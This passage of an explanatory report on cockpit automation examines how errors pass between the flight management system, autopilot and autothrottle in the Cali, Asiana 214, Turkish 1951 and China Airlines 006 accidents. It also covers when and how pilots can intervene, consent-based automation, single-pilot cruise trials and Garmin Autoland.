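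Xu also cites Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in which more automation improved performance and reduced workload but worsened situational awareness and manual skills. The meta-analysis is stronger statistical evidence for the general concern than any single cockpit study, but it compares degrees of automation and does not show which of the five items people lose when they supervise a second layer.

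### Whether path and energy are enough

A pilot could object that most of this knowledge is unnecessary. An aircraft has to be in the right place, at the right height and speed, and a pilot who keeps track of those can correct any error without knowing which computer caused it. Pilots often combine height and speed into one quantity, energy, which engineers can express as a height:

E = h + V²/2g

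Here h is the altitude, V is the airspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots, the speed term equals about 7,100 feet. Being 2,300 feet too high is therefore equivalent to being about 60 knots too fast.

This is a good argument in the tailwind example, where the aircraft has too much energy in either mode and the remedy is to add drag or fly further. A pilot can notice the problem without a computer. A common rule of thumb allows three miles for every thousand feet of descent, so a pilot with 9,000 feet to lose and only 20 miles to go knows that the aircraft is too high.

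Some evidence also suggests that pilots keep the skills this approach requires. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. Pilots in the 2007 study also concentrated on basic flight information.

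However, a pilot cannot tell from path and energy alone what the automation is about to do. On the 737-300, a programmed descent will not begin unless the pilot has set the panel altitude below the cruising altitude. If the pilot forgets, everything looks right until the aircraft passes the top of descent. At 400 knots, each further minute of level flight leaves it another 2,100 feet above the path. A pilot who knows about the panel altitude can prevent this error, which is otherwise noticeable from the path only after it has started to grow.

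The correction can also depend on the mode. Pulling back the thrust levers is the right response when aborting a takeoff, whatever the pilot knows about the autothrottle. At 40 knots, though, this works reliably only if the pilot also disconnects the autothrottle or keeps holding the levers back.

Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* takes a position between the two, arguing that pilots do not need to know the engineering details but must know how the system gets its information, what it controls, and which targets it is trying to achieve. This is a sensible standard, although the targets can be much harder to know with an FMS than with an autopilot. The paper also warns that such knowledge provides only a framework.

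Sarter and Woods found the same limitation. Three of their 20 pilots could describe how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but did not use this knowledge when they had to explain how to stop. Teaching these three more facts about the automation might not have helped them. Other pilots had gaps in their knowledge that they had never noticed, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

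A pilot needs to know the parts of the logic that would change what the pilot does or watches for. In the tailwind descent, it helps to know that the path depends on a wind forecast, that the elevator may be holding either the path or the speed, and that a speed limit may cause a switch between the two. Knowing how the FMS calculates the path backward from the airport is much less useful, except to explain why a wrong forecast puts the top of descent in the wrong place.

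## How errors pass from one layer to another

In a cockpit with several automated systems, the one that behaves strangely may not be where the error began. An autopilot may turn towards a mountain because the flight management system (FMS) sent it a bad course. It may also let the speed fall because another system has stopped adding thrust. Errors can pass between systems in at least four ways.

| Route | What happens | Accident |
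|---|---|---|
| Downwards | The managing layer gives a wrong target, and the executing layer follows it correctly | American Airlines 965, Cali, 1995 |
| Sideways | A change in one automated system alters what another does | Asiana 214, San Francisco, 2013 |
| Upwards | A false sensor reading puts one system in a mode that the others do not share | Turkish Airlines 1951, Amsterdam, 2009 |
| Hidden | Automation compensates for a fault until it reaches its limit | China Airlines 006, over the Pacific, 1985 |

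The investigators did not sort the accidents this way, and each accident had several causes. Only the Cali accident began with a wrong target in an FMS. The Asiana and Turkish accidents mainly involved the autopilot and the autothrottle, which are executing systems, so they are better evidence about connections between automated systems in general than about management automation.

### The wrong beacon at Cali

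American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995 when it hit a mountain at about 8,900 feet. Four of the 163 people on board survived. The sky was clear enough for a visual approach, and investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft. This account follows the *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official report by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil.

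The controller cleared the flight to the Cali radio beacon and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a beacon on the way. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered a direct course in the flight management system (FMS). In that version of the software, entering a direct course removed all the points between the aircraft and its destination, including Tulua, from the display.

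A minute later, the controller offered a straight-in landing on runway 19 instead of the runway the crew had planned for. The flight was running late, and the two pilots took four seconds to agree to the change. They now had to find a new chart, set up a new approach and descend faster, while looking for a beacon that was no longer on the map.

The approach chart showed another beacon, Rozo, with the identifier R. Typing R into the FMS produced a list of 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first. The first was Romeo, in Bogotá, about 132 miles east-northeast of Cali. Rozo was not on the list. Colombia had given both beacons the letter R, but the database could not hold two entries under the same identifier, so its supplier, which also supplied the charts, had kept R for the beacon at the larger city. A pilot who wanted Rozo had to type its full name.

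One of the pilots selected Romeo and executed the change. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute. Both layers were working correctly, because the FMS had calculated a course to the selected beacon and the aircraft was following it. A device that compared the aircraft's track with its target would have found no error.

The aircraft also kept descending. The crew had clearance down to 5,000 feet for an approach along a valley, but the aircraft had left the valley and was heading into the mountains beside it, so descending to that altitude was now dangerous.

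When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the map showed a white dashed line pointing off the screen to the east-northeast. The line turned solid magenta when they executed the change. The pilots could have seen that the course was wrong, but the map showed no terrain, and it did not show beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them. The crew believed they had selected Rozo and that Tulua was still ahead. The captain kept trying to find Tulua through the FMS after the aircraft had passed it.

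The wrong target took the aircraft off its route, but the crew chose the final heading themselves. When they realised they were off course, they turned right, back towards the line of the runway, with a mountain now in between. The ground proximity warning sounded about 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The first officer applied full power and raised the nose, but neither pilot retracted the speedbrakes. According to an initial study that Aeronautica Civil cites, retracting them one second into the manoeuvre would have put the aircraft about 150 feet above the point of impact and still climbing.

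The investigators listed four probable causes, all involving the crew, who failed to prepare the approach, abandon it, keep track of the terrain, or go back to basic radio navigation when the FMS became confusing. American's rules required a pilot to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a course change, and the crew did neither. The investigators listed the FMS among the contributing factors because it removed the intermediate points and named beacons differently from the charts. They did not blame the controller, who had no radar to see the aircraft leave its course.

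The managing layer made this mistake easier. Both beacons transmitted the same letter on the same frequency, but a pilot tuning a receiver by hand near Cali would probably have picked up the closer one. The flight management system could fly to a beacon far out of radio range, so choosing the wrong one had a much larger effect.

### The autothrottle in the Asiana accident

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, from the American accident investigation agency, describes how the pilot flying tried to descend faster. *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a summary of the accident, adds the altitudes and the first change in the autothrottle's mode:

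1. The autothrottle was in speed mode, using the engines to control airspeed.
2. The pilot selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, in case the crew had to abandon the landing, but the aircraft was already below 2,000 feet. It started to climb, and the autothrottle switched to thrust mode.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
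4. The autothrottle switched to hold mode, in which it does not control airspeed.
5. The pilot lowered the nose to descend faster, and the engines stayed at idle.

The pilot's actions triggered the last mode change, but he had not asked for it. In flight level change mode, the elevator holds the speed while the engines provide a set thrust. Disconnecting the autopilot therefore left the pilot to hold the speed with the elevator. He and his colleagues thought the autothrottle was still controlling the speed.

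The earlier equation for the executing layer's next mode treated that layer as one system. A version for the autothrottle alone has to include the autopilot:

mₜ′ = M(x, r, mₜ, mₐ, p)

Here mₜ and mₐ are the modes of the autothrottle and the autopilot, r is the autothrottle's target, and p now includes the thrust levers as well as the panel. If a hypothetical autopilot has eight vertical modes and an autothrottle has five, a pilot who studies them separately learns 13 modes, but the two systems together could have up to 40 combinations. Designers rule many of these out, but a pilot still has to know which remain and how one leads to another.

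The mode display showed that the autothrottle was in hold mode, and the airspeed indicator showed the speed falling. According to the NTSB, none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change. KQED reported that Asiana argued the crew had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour.

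The NTSB put more of the responsibility on the crew. According to its finding of probable cause, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, monitored airspeed inadequately, and abandoned the approach too late. The NTSB listed the complexity of the systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them as contributing factors. *Asiana 214*, AIN's report on the NTSB's hearing, adds that some of the airline's instructors did not understand the autothrottle well.

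The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation from the investigation, also reports that Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and that its crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. According to the presentation, the pilot flying had plenty of experience but lacked critical manual flying skills.

The accident partly supports the argument that pilots can rely on path and energy. A pilot who noticed the low airspeed could have added thrust without knowing which mode the autothrottle was in. But a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to check it, so misunderstanding a mode can lead to poor monitoring.

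### One false altimeter reading at Amsterdam

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) traced the accident to a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground with radio waves. The Boeing 737-800 had two, and the left one read −8 feet while the aircraft was still on its approach.

| System | Reading on its side | What it did or showed |
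|---|---|---|
| Left primary flight display | −8 feet | Showed the false height |
| Right primary flight display | Correct | Showed the true height |
| Autothrottle | −8 feet | Reduced thrust to idle, as it would just before touchdown |
| Right autopilot | Correct | Followed the radio beam towards the runway |

The false reading came from a sensor, below any automated controller, and passed up to the autothrottle, causing it to enter retard flare, a mode that removes thrust for landing. The autopilot stayed in an approach mode. Dekker, who wrote a human factors report for the Board, points out that the autothrottle was no longer following the selected speed or protecting the aircraft from flying too slowly.

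With the engines at idle, the speed dropped. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the beam, because lift depends on the square of the airspeed and a slower wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle. The UK Flight Safety Committee (2009) gives the final approach speed as about 144 knots. If an aircraft slows from 144 knots to 120, the wing needs a lift coefficient (its lift for a given speed and air density) that is larger by this factor:

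(144/120)² = 1.44

An aircraft can stay on the beam even as it gets dangerously slow, until the wing can no longer supply enough lift and stalls. Because the autopilot was correctly holding the aircraft on the beam, the autothrottle's error was harder to notice from the flight path.

Several things made the idle thrust seem normal. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in close to the runway, so it had to join the descent path from above. The crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute to reach it, and a pilot in that position would expect low thrust. Dekker found no autothrottle indication unique to retard flare, and no warning or failure light for the altimeter.

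The crew knew that the left altimeter was giving trouble, but according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they did not know, and could not have known, that the autothrottle was using its reading. The altimeter system had classed the reading as valid. The manuals on board had no procedure for errors in this system, and the pilots' training had not covered such errors in enough detail for them to see why they mattered. A pilot who knew about the bad reading but not the connection to the autothrottle could reasonably have treated the problem as a fault in one display.

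The crew had also tried to engage a second autopilot during the approach. The left autopilot would not engage and the right one disengaged, because both can be on together only if the pilots have tuned the landing beam and selected approach mode (AeroSafety World, 2010). This gave the crew another problem to sort out, unrelated to the false height.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the Dutch Safety Board's final report, the circumstances that converged included the controllers' handling of the flight, the altimeter fault, and a crew that did not follow standard procedures or respond to signs that it should abandon the approach. *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* reports that the first officer was still in line training and that a third pilot was on board to help monitor the flight. None of the three noticed the nose gradually rising. The crew applied thrust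 only when the stall warning shook the control column, just below 500 feet, according to the summary that accompanies the Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009*.

The same altimeter had malfunctioned twice before, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. Neither event led to a crash. The fault was dangerous mainly when combined with a hurried approach and pilots who were not watching the speed.

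### The hidden fault on China Airlines 006

China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet on 19 February 1985 when its outer right engine lost thrust. Almost four minutes later, the aircraft rolled over and dived towards the Pacific. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured, and aerodynamic forces had torn off parts of the tail.

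The Boeing 747 in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) had an early managing layer, the performance management system. It commanded the autopilot to hold 41,000 feet and moved the throttles to hold the cruising speed. A separate navigation system gave the autopilot its track. After a gust increased the speed, the performance management system reduced thrust. When it advanced the throttles again, three engines responded but the outer right one did not.

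The extra thrust on the left tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, so it turned the control wheel to the left, up to a limit of about 23 degrees. The table applies the earlier formula for an actuator's reserve, 1 − |u|/uₘₐₓ, to the wheel angles from the flight recorder.

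| Time | Wheel to the left | Bank | Autopilot's reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | About 2° left | 0.69 |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | About 3° left | 0.13 |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | About 3° left | 0 |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | Level | 0 |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° | 23° right | Almost 0 |
| 10:14:50 | 20°, then back to centre | 64° right | Autopilot off |

Until the autopilot reached its limit, the attitude display showed the aircraft banked slightly to the left. By about 10:14, the aircraft's heading had changed by only 4 degrees. The control wheel showed how much correction the autopilot was applying, but the captain was not holding it, and pilots do not normally include it in their instrument scan.

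The captain was watching the airspeed, which had been falling steadily. The managing layer's target was still 41,000 feet, although the aircraft's long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000. He turned that layer off at about 10:14:30 to descend, then disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster. The wheel returned to centre within a few seconds, which removed the correction the autopilot had been making.

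The pilots then saw the horizon on their attitude displays rotate and concluded the displays had failed. The flight engineer thought the other three engines had failed too. The NTSB found that the displays and those three engines had been working.

The probable cause of the accident was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. Over-reliance on the autopilot contributed to the accident, because the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Under Boeing's training manual, pilots in this situation were supposed to trim the rudder and then disengage the autopilot, but the captain had not done so. The flight engineer had left a bleed air valve open and had tried to restart the engine well above the maximum altitude for a restart. Investigators also considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but did not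 find that it had impaired the captain's performance.

### How compensation uses up the operator's time

This kind of fault gives little warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a disturbance grows by 1 unit a minute, and control is lost when it reaches 10. Without automation, the operator sees a deviation almost immediately and has nearly 10 minutes to deal with it.

Now add automation that can absorb 8 units. The process looks normal for eight minutes. The deviation becomes visible only after that, and the operator has 2 minutes left. In general, the time available after the first visible deviation is:

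t = (L − A)/r

Suppose control is lost when a disturbance reaches 10 units, and the disturbance grows by 1 unit per minute. If better automation can absorb 9 units, the operator gets only 1 minute of warning. Automation that absorbs more therefore shortens the warning unless it also raises the level at which control is lost.

Taking over manually can make things worse. At nine minutes, the visible deviation is only 1 unit, but the automation is still absorbing another 8. An operator who sees only the 1 unit and switches the automation off has to correct all 9 at once.

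On Flight 006, about 2 minutes 33 seconds passed between the engine's failure to respond and the autopilot reaching its limit. The captain disconnected the autopilot 67 seconds later, when the aircraft was already in a 64-degree bank. The pattern resembles the example, although this crew knew about the engine and could see the speed falling. But the autopilot hid how much correction the aircraft needed to stay level.

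The compensation was also useful. If the disturbance in the example stops at 6 units, the automation handles it without the operator having to act. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and each time the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on. Removing the compensation would make every engine problem more demanding for crews, including the many they handle well.

### How often mode and FMS errors appear

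Four accidents can show how errors pass between systems, but not how common such errors are. The FAA's 1996 and 2013 reviews drew on much more material, but they list weaknesses without giving a rate per flight. Both reviews list problems with mode awareness, so these problems persisted through 17 years of new aircraft and training.

The nearest figure is still the Flight Safety Foundation's, which links such errors to more than 20 per cent of approach-and-landing accidents. It covers only two years, and says nothing about how often the same errors occur on flights that land safely. Let a be the share of accidents that involve such an error and f the share of all flights that do. An accident is then R times as likely on a flight with the error as on one without it:

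R = a(1 − f) / [f(1 − a)]

If a and f are both 20 per cent, R is 1, and the errors have no association with accidents. If a is still 20 per cent but f is only 2 per cent, R is about 12, so the accident figure alone does not determine R. Even a high R would not prove that the errors caused the accidents, because being rushed may lead a crew both to choose the wrong mode and to fly a poor approach.

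Accident investigators can also miss these errors. The flight data recorder on the Cali aircraft did not store the beacons, speeds and altitudes the pilots had selected. Investigators could reconstruct the route only because a memory circuit from the flight management computer survived the crash. If the crash had destroyed it, they might have known that the aircraft turned the wrong way but not why.

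Pilots are more likely to file a voluntary report about an event that surprised them than about a mode error they corrected in two seconds. Trained observers on ordinary flights avoid some of this bias, but they can record only what they notice, and pilots may be more careful when they are being observed.

### Whether the safety record answers the concern

Airline accident rates fell over the decades in which this automation spread, which suggests that its errors do little harm overall. This is a strong argument for keeping the FMS in airliners. The FMS holds a planned path accurately for hours and frees the crew for other work, which prevents accidents that investigators never see.

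The record is weaker evidence about the managing layer itself, because other safety measures improved in the same period. The FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, an account of the Cali accident, describes the crash as the catalyst for requiring terrain awareness and warning systems on transport aircraft. Any later drop in the number of airliners hitting mountains would be partly due to those systems.

The overall accident rate can also fall while one type of accident becomes more common. In a hypothetical example, accidents fall from 10 to 3 per ten million flights, but those involving errors passed between automated systems rise from 1 to 2, and so grow from a tenth of the total to two-thirds.

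After the Asiana investigation, Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that automation had made aviation safer but that the crew had relied on systems without fully understanding how they interacted (Military Aerospace, *NTSB*, 2014). He also warned that designers had unwittingly created opportunities for new types of error, some potentially more serious than those they were trying to prevent (WGBH, *NTSB*, 2014).

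The safety record supports keeping the automation, but it can't show whether the connections between its parts are as safe as they could be. Before the Cali accident, Boeing had changed the 757's software to keep intermediate points on the display, but the accident aircraft did not have the update. With it, the FMS would still have handled navigation, and Tulua would have stayed on the crew's map.

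## When and at which layer an operator can intervene

To correct an error, an operator needs authority to act, a control that works at the right layer, and enough time. The Cali crew had the authority to climb and controls that worked, but only seconds were left after the ground proximity warning. A managing layer makes the right control harder to choose, because it gives the operator more places to intervene and more chances to pick one that has no effect.

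### Authority and a working control

Designers can limit a pilot's authority. Billings compared the American F-16, a fly-by-wire fighter with hard limits that its pilot could not exceed, with the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27, fly-by-wire fighters with soft limits. Their pilots could exceed the limits, but the aircraft became steadily harder to handle. The MD-11 also had soft limits, which pilots overrode by applying more force to the controls. Billings argued that hard limits put the designers in ultimate command, although the pilot is still responsible for the flight. He admitted that emergencies in which a pilot must exceed a limit are so rare that there is little evidence for either design.

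An operator's authority to intervene also depends on other people. A first officer alone in the cockpit can enter a new destination in the flight management system (FMS), but the captain is responsible for that choice and may want to make it.

An operator can use a control that works and still be using the wrong one. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment who forgot to engage a mode for their new targets had the authority and time to intervene, but the targets they typed had no effect on the aircraft. The reverse mistake is to fix only the lower layer. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot because the flight plan is wrong can fly safely by hand, but the FMS will follow the same wrong plan if the pilot later hands the steering back to it.

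In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" hides such differences. They want descriptions of a system to cover what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any real effect. They write about AI decision systems, but the same questions are useful in a cockpit.

### What each intervention costs

A pilot who dislikes what the aircraft is doing has three main options.

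| Intervention | Example | What keeps working | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the managing layer's goal | Enter a new route in the FMS | All the automation | Time and attention for typing and checking |
| Override the executing layer's target | Select a heading on the panel | The autopilot | The pilot must supply each later target |
| Take manual control | Disconnect the autopilot | Flight control computers, if the aircraft has them | Continuous attention to flying |

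Billings noted that reprogramming the FMS could be so cumbersome that pilots often found it easier to revert to a lower level of automation. He called this a problem in itself, because the lower level may lack some of the protection that the full configuration provides.

For example, suppose the flight plan requires an aircraft to stay above 10,000 feet until it passes a certain point. The FMS includes this constraint in its path. If the pilot selects a vertical speed on the panel instead, the autopilot will descend through 10,000 feet unless the pilot has also set that altitude on the panel. The pilot has taken over enforcing the constraint from the FMS, possibly without thinking of it as a task.

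Taking manual control can remove or change automatic functions that the pilot may rely on. Some aircraft depend on automatic stabilisation, and Billings warned that flying them without it can be extremely demanding. Disconnecting the autopilot ends any correction it was making, as on China Airlines 006, and can change what the autothrottle does, as on Asiana 214.

Eraslan and colleagues tested another kind of intervention, in which the autopilot keeps flying but the pilot adjusts how hard it works. Near an actuator's limit, their autopilot calculates its command as:

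u = (u₀ + μuᵦ)/(1 + μ)

Here u₀ is the command the autopilot would otherwise give, uᵦ is the start of a buffer zone below the limit, and μ is a number that the pilot sets with a lever. Suppose an elevator can move 20 degrees, the buffer starts at 15, and the autopilot wants 19. The command stays at 19 degrees when μ is 0, but falls to 17 when μ is 1 and to 16 when μ is 3. Raising μ from 0 to 3 therefore increases the elevator's reserve from 5 per cent of its range to 20 per cent, but the aircraft follows its commanded path less closely.

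Eraslan and colleagues report that interactions based on this reserve, including this one, reduced tracking errors and preserved more of the reserve in their simulations. Their participants were an airline pilot and several university students. A sound alerted participants to each fault, and a coloured line on the screen showed its severity. A pilot facing a real fault might have to work out the severity first, which could take longer than moving the lever.

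### Forty seconds above the ground

An aircraft 1,000 feet above the ground and descending at 1,500 feet per minute will reach the ground in 40 seconds. In that time, the pilot has to notice the problem, diagnose it, choose which layer of automation to intervene at, and act, and the aircraft has to respond.

Suppose a pilot takes 5 seconds to notice a problem, 10 to diagnose it and 3 to choose a response. A new FMS entry then takes 30 seconds, while selecting a heading takes 3. These times are illustrative, and real ones vary with the pilot, the aircraft and the change being made.

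| Step | FMS entry | Heading selection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, diagnose and choose | 18 s | 18 s |
| Act | 30 s | 3 s |
| Total | 48 s | 21 s |
| Time left before impact | None | 19 s |

The pilot who uses the keyboard does not finish typing before the aircraft hits the ground. Even if the pilot noticed the problem, diagnosed it and chose a response instantly, only 10 seconds would remain after the entry.

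Selecting a heading is quick, but it only turns the aircraft, which keeps descending. At 3 degrees per second, a common rate of turn, the aircraft can turn 57 degrees in the remaining 19 seconds. That might be enough to avoid a hill ahead if the ground to one side is lower. If the ground is flat, the pilot has to stop the descent instead.

Stopping the descent also takes time. A descent of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. With a gentle upward acceleration of a tenth of gravity, or 3.2 feet per second squared, the aircraft needs about 8 seconds to level off and loses another 98 feet:

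25²/(2 × 3.2) ≈ 98 feet

The aircraft therefore has to start levelling off within about 36 seconds. A pilot who engages an altitude hold mode or pulls the nose up can do that with time to spare. This close to the ground, it also makes sense to stop the descent before diagnosing the problem, so that the 10 seconds of diagnosis don't delay the recovery.

The FMS is still the better tool over a longer period. If each change on the panel takes 3 seconds, ten changes take as long as one 30-second FMS entry, and the pilot has to remember to make each one at the right moment. A sensible crew would use the panel to deal with the immediate problem and then correct the flight plan in the FMS. With two pilots, one can fly while the other types, but a pilot alone has to do one and then the other.

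### Consent and exception

Designers can also have the automation wait for the operator's approval or proceed unless the operator objects. Billings called these management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation pursues its goals by itself but needs approval before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The first example he knew of was the A320's programmed descent. Under management by exception, the automation does everything needed to complete the mission unless the pilot intervenes. An FMS that flies a whole route as programmed works largely this way.

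Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. Suppose an automated system proposes 1,000 changes, 10 of them wrong, and a busy operator fails to answer 50. Under management by consent, all 50 are blocked, though nearly all of them were right, while under management by exception all 50 go through, of which one in a hundred is wrong on average.

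Whether automation should wait for the operator's consent depends on whether doing nothing is safe. An A320 that waits for consent at the top of descent ends up too high, which the crew can usually correct. But if the cabin loses pressure and the crew are unconscious, waiting for consent to an emergency descent could kill everyone on board.

Consent keeps pilots aware of what the automation intends to do and gives them a chance to stop it. Billings worried that it could become perfunctory. In the example, an operator who approves every proposal without reading it stops none of the 10 errors, and the approval step only takes up time. But because the operator is still right 99 per cent of the time, weeks may pass without any sign that something is wrong with the habit.

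Requiring more approvals could make this worse. Billings warned that pilots resent tasks whose only purpose is to check that they are still there, and find ways to bypass them. He wanted tasks that pilots would see as relevant to the flight, and suggested asking for consent at each new phase. A request at the top of descent meets that standard fairly well, because the pilot may have just heard something from a controller that isn't in the FMS. If asked to confirm each small change in speed, pilots would probably press the button reflexively.

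There is also some evidence that a human check can fail to improve decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. These results do not come from cockpits, and a pilot's approval could still catch errors that matter. But designers should not count that approval as an independent safeguard without testing it.

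### Evidence on returning to control

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when people have to take over decisions from a failed system. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. The levels of automation were recommending decisions, acting with consent, acting unless vetoed, and full automation.

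When the expert system failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. They had taken in the basic information but understood the situation less well. The loss was smaller when people had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working on a problem to passively watching someone or something else solve it.

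This gives some support to management by consent, at least when the operator actually considers each decision. The expert system also made navigation choices, which is closer to what an FMS does than to what an autopilot does. But the experiment had no separate executing layer that could fail, so it could not show whether people would look for the fault in the right place.

The meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) also found that people performed worse when automation failed. This drop in performance was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. An FMS and an autopilot both select actions.

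In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. They did not find the expected trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens operators' awareness or their performance after a failure. They questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to work of this kind.

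Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. They objected to its choice of automation, its lack of a measure of routine performance, and how it assessed situational awareness. They also thought that the study might have had too few participants to detect the effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off.

A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists. But licensed operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues to consult, and any of these could reduce the harm. The laboratory results are good evidence that automation can make it harder to take over, but they don't reliably show how much harder it is for a trained crew.

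Pressing the button to take over is quick. In another experiment by Eraslan and colleagues, 15 people, only one of them a pilot, took control from an autopilot after hearing an alert. They reacted to it in about one second, whether it sounded immediately after the fault or several seconds later. They had practised the task and had only one possible response, so this second includes the last step of the time budget but almost no diagnosis.

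| When the alert came | Time from fault to takeover | Increase in tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.98 s | 82 |
| After 1.1 s | 2.12 s | 26 |
| After 5.5 s | 6.64 s | 216 |

The last column compares the ten seconds after the fault with the ten seconds before it. Eraslan and colleagues use it to measure how smooth the transfer was, and conclude that a late alert makes the transfer rougher. But with the late alert, the failing autopilot was still in control for the first 6.64 seconds after the fault, so much of the 216 may be the autopilot's error. In a milder version with three participants, the late takeover came 11.06 seconds after the fault, so the column's figure for that case doesn't cover the transfer.

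### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have asked regulators to consider letting one pilot fly a large airliner during cruise while the other rests. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations and requires it to be as safe as flying with two pilots. This arrangement would change all three conditions for intervention. The pilot on duty would have every control in the cockpit but would lack the captain's authority if the captain were asleep, and would have to wait for help.

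Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They give three main reasons:

- Sensors cannot yet detect an incapacitated pilot as reliably as a colleague can. In one simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average.
- Nobody is there to check the pilot's entries and decisions.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.

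Rutten and colleagues work for Dutch and German research institutes, and their conclusions do not bind EASA. They also lacked details of the systems manufacturers plan to install, so they concluded that nobody has shown the idea to be safe enough, not that it is unsafe. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency will need more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot operations on large airliners.

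The loss of cross-checking matters especially for the FMS. American's rules required the Cali pilots to get a colleague's approval for a course change, which a pilot alone in the cockpit could not do. Rutten and colleagues think aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but certainly not every decision with current technology.

The simulator trials show that a person with the authority to intervene may have to wait before using it. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes nine crews who each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator, one with a sick passenger and one with a double hydraulic failure. In both, the first officer flew alone while the captain was out of the cockpit. After being called back, the captain was not supposed to act or take part in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for the effects of sleep.

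At a ground speed of 480 knots, an airliner covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes. A first officer who needed to divert could either change the destination alone or wait for the captain and possibly fly away from the best airport. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted without waiting. Four of those crews chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. Another first officer waited and kept flying towards Iceland, which left the crew with fewer options in the British Isles.

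Most captains also started helping before the 15 minutes were up, in five of the nine runs with the sick passenger and six of the nine with the hydraulic failure. Several pilots said a fixed waiting time was artificial. That is understandable, but a person who has just woken up is not a good judge of whether they are fit to help.

These captains had waited awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar and were back in the cockpit about two minutes after the call, so the trials provide little evidence of how a sleepy captain would perform. The trials also had no comparison group of crews who stayed together throughout. Two pilots together might have made some of the same poor choices at first and then changed their minds. Rutten and colleagues present the results as a way to find potential problems, not as an estimate of how often those problems would occur.

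The autopilot kept working after the double hydraulic failure, and several pilots said this made their workload manageable. One said it would have been really hard to fly by hand. A lone pilot flying by hand would have little attention left for changing the route in the FMS, so reverting to manual control in the lower layer could also make the upper layer hard to use.

### Autoland with two conscious pilots

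Garmin's Emergency Autoland can take over and land a small aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated. It acts as management automation when it chooses an airport, plans a route, and uses the autopilot and autothrottle to fly there. It also lowers the landing gear and flaps, brakes after landing, and shuts down the engines.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency, from activation to landing, on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed. On the way, it broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated.

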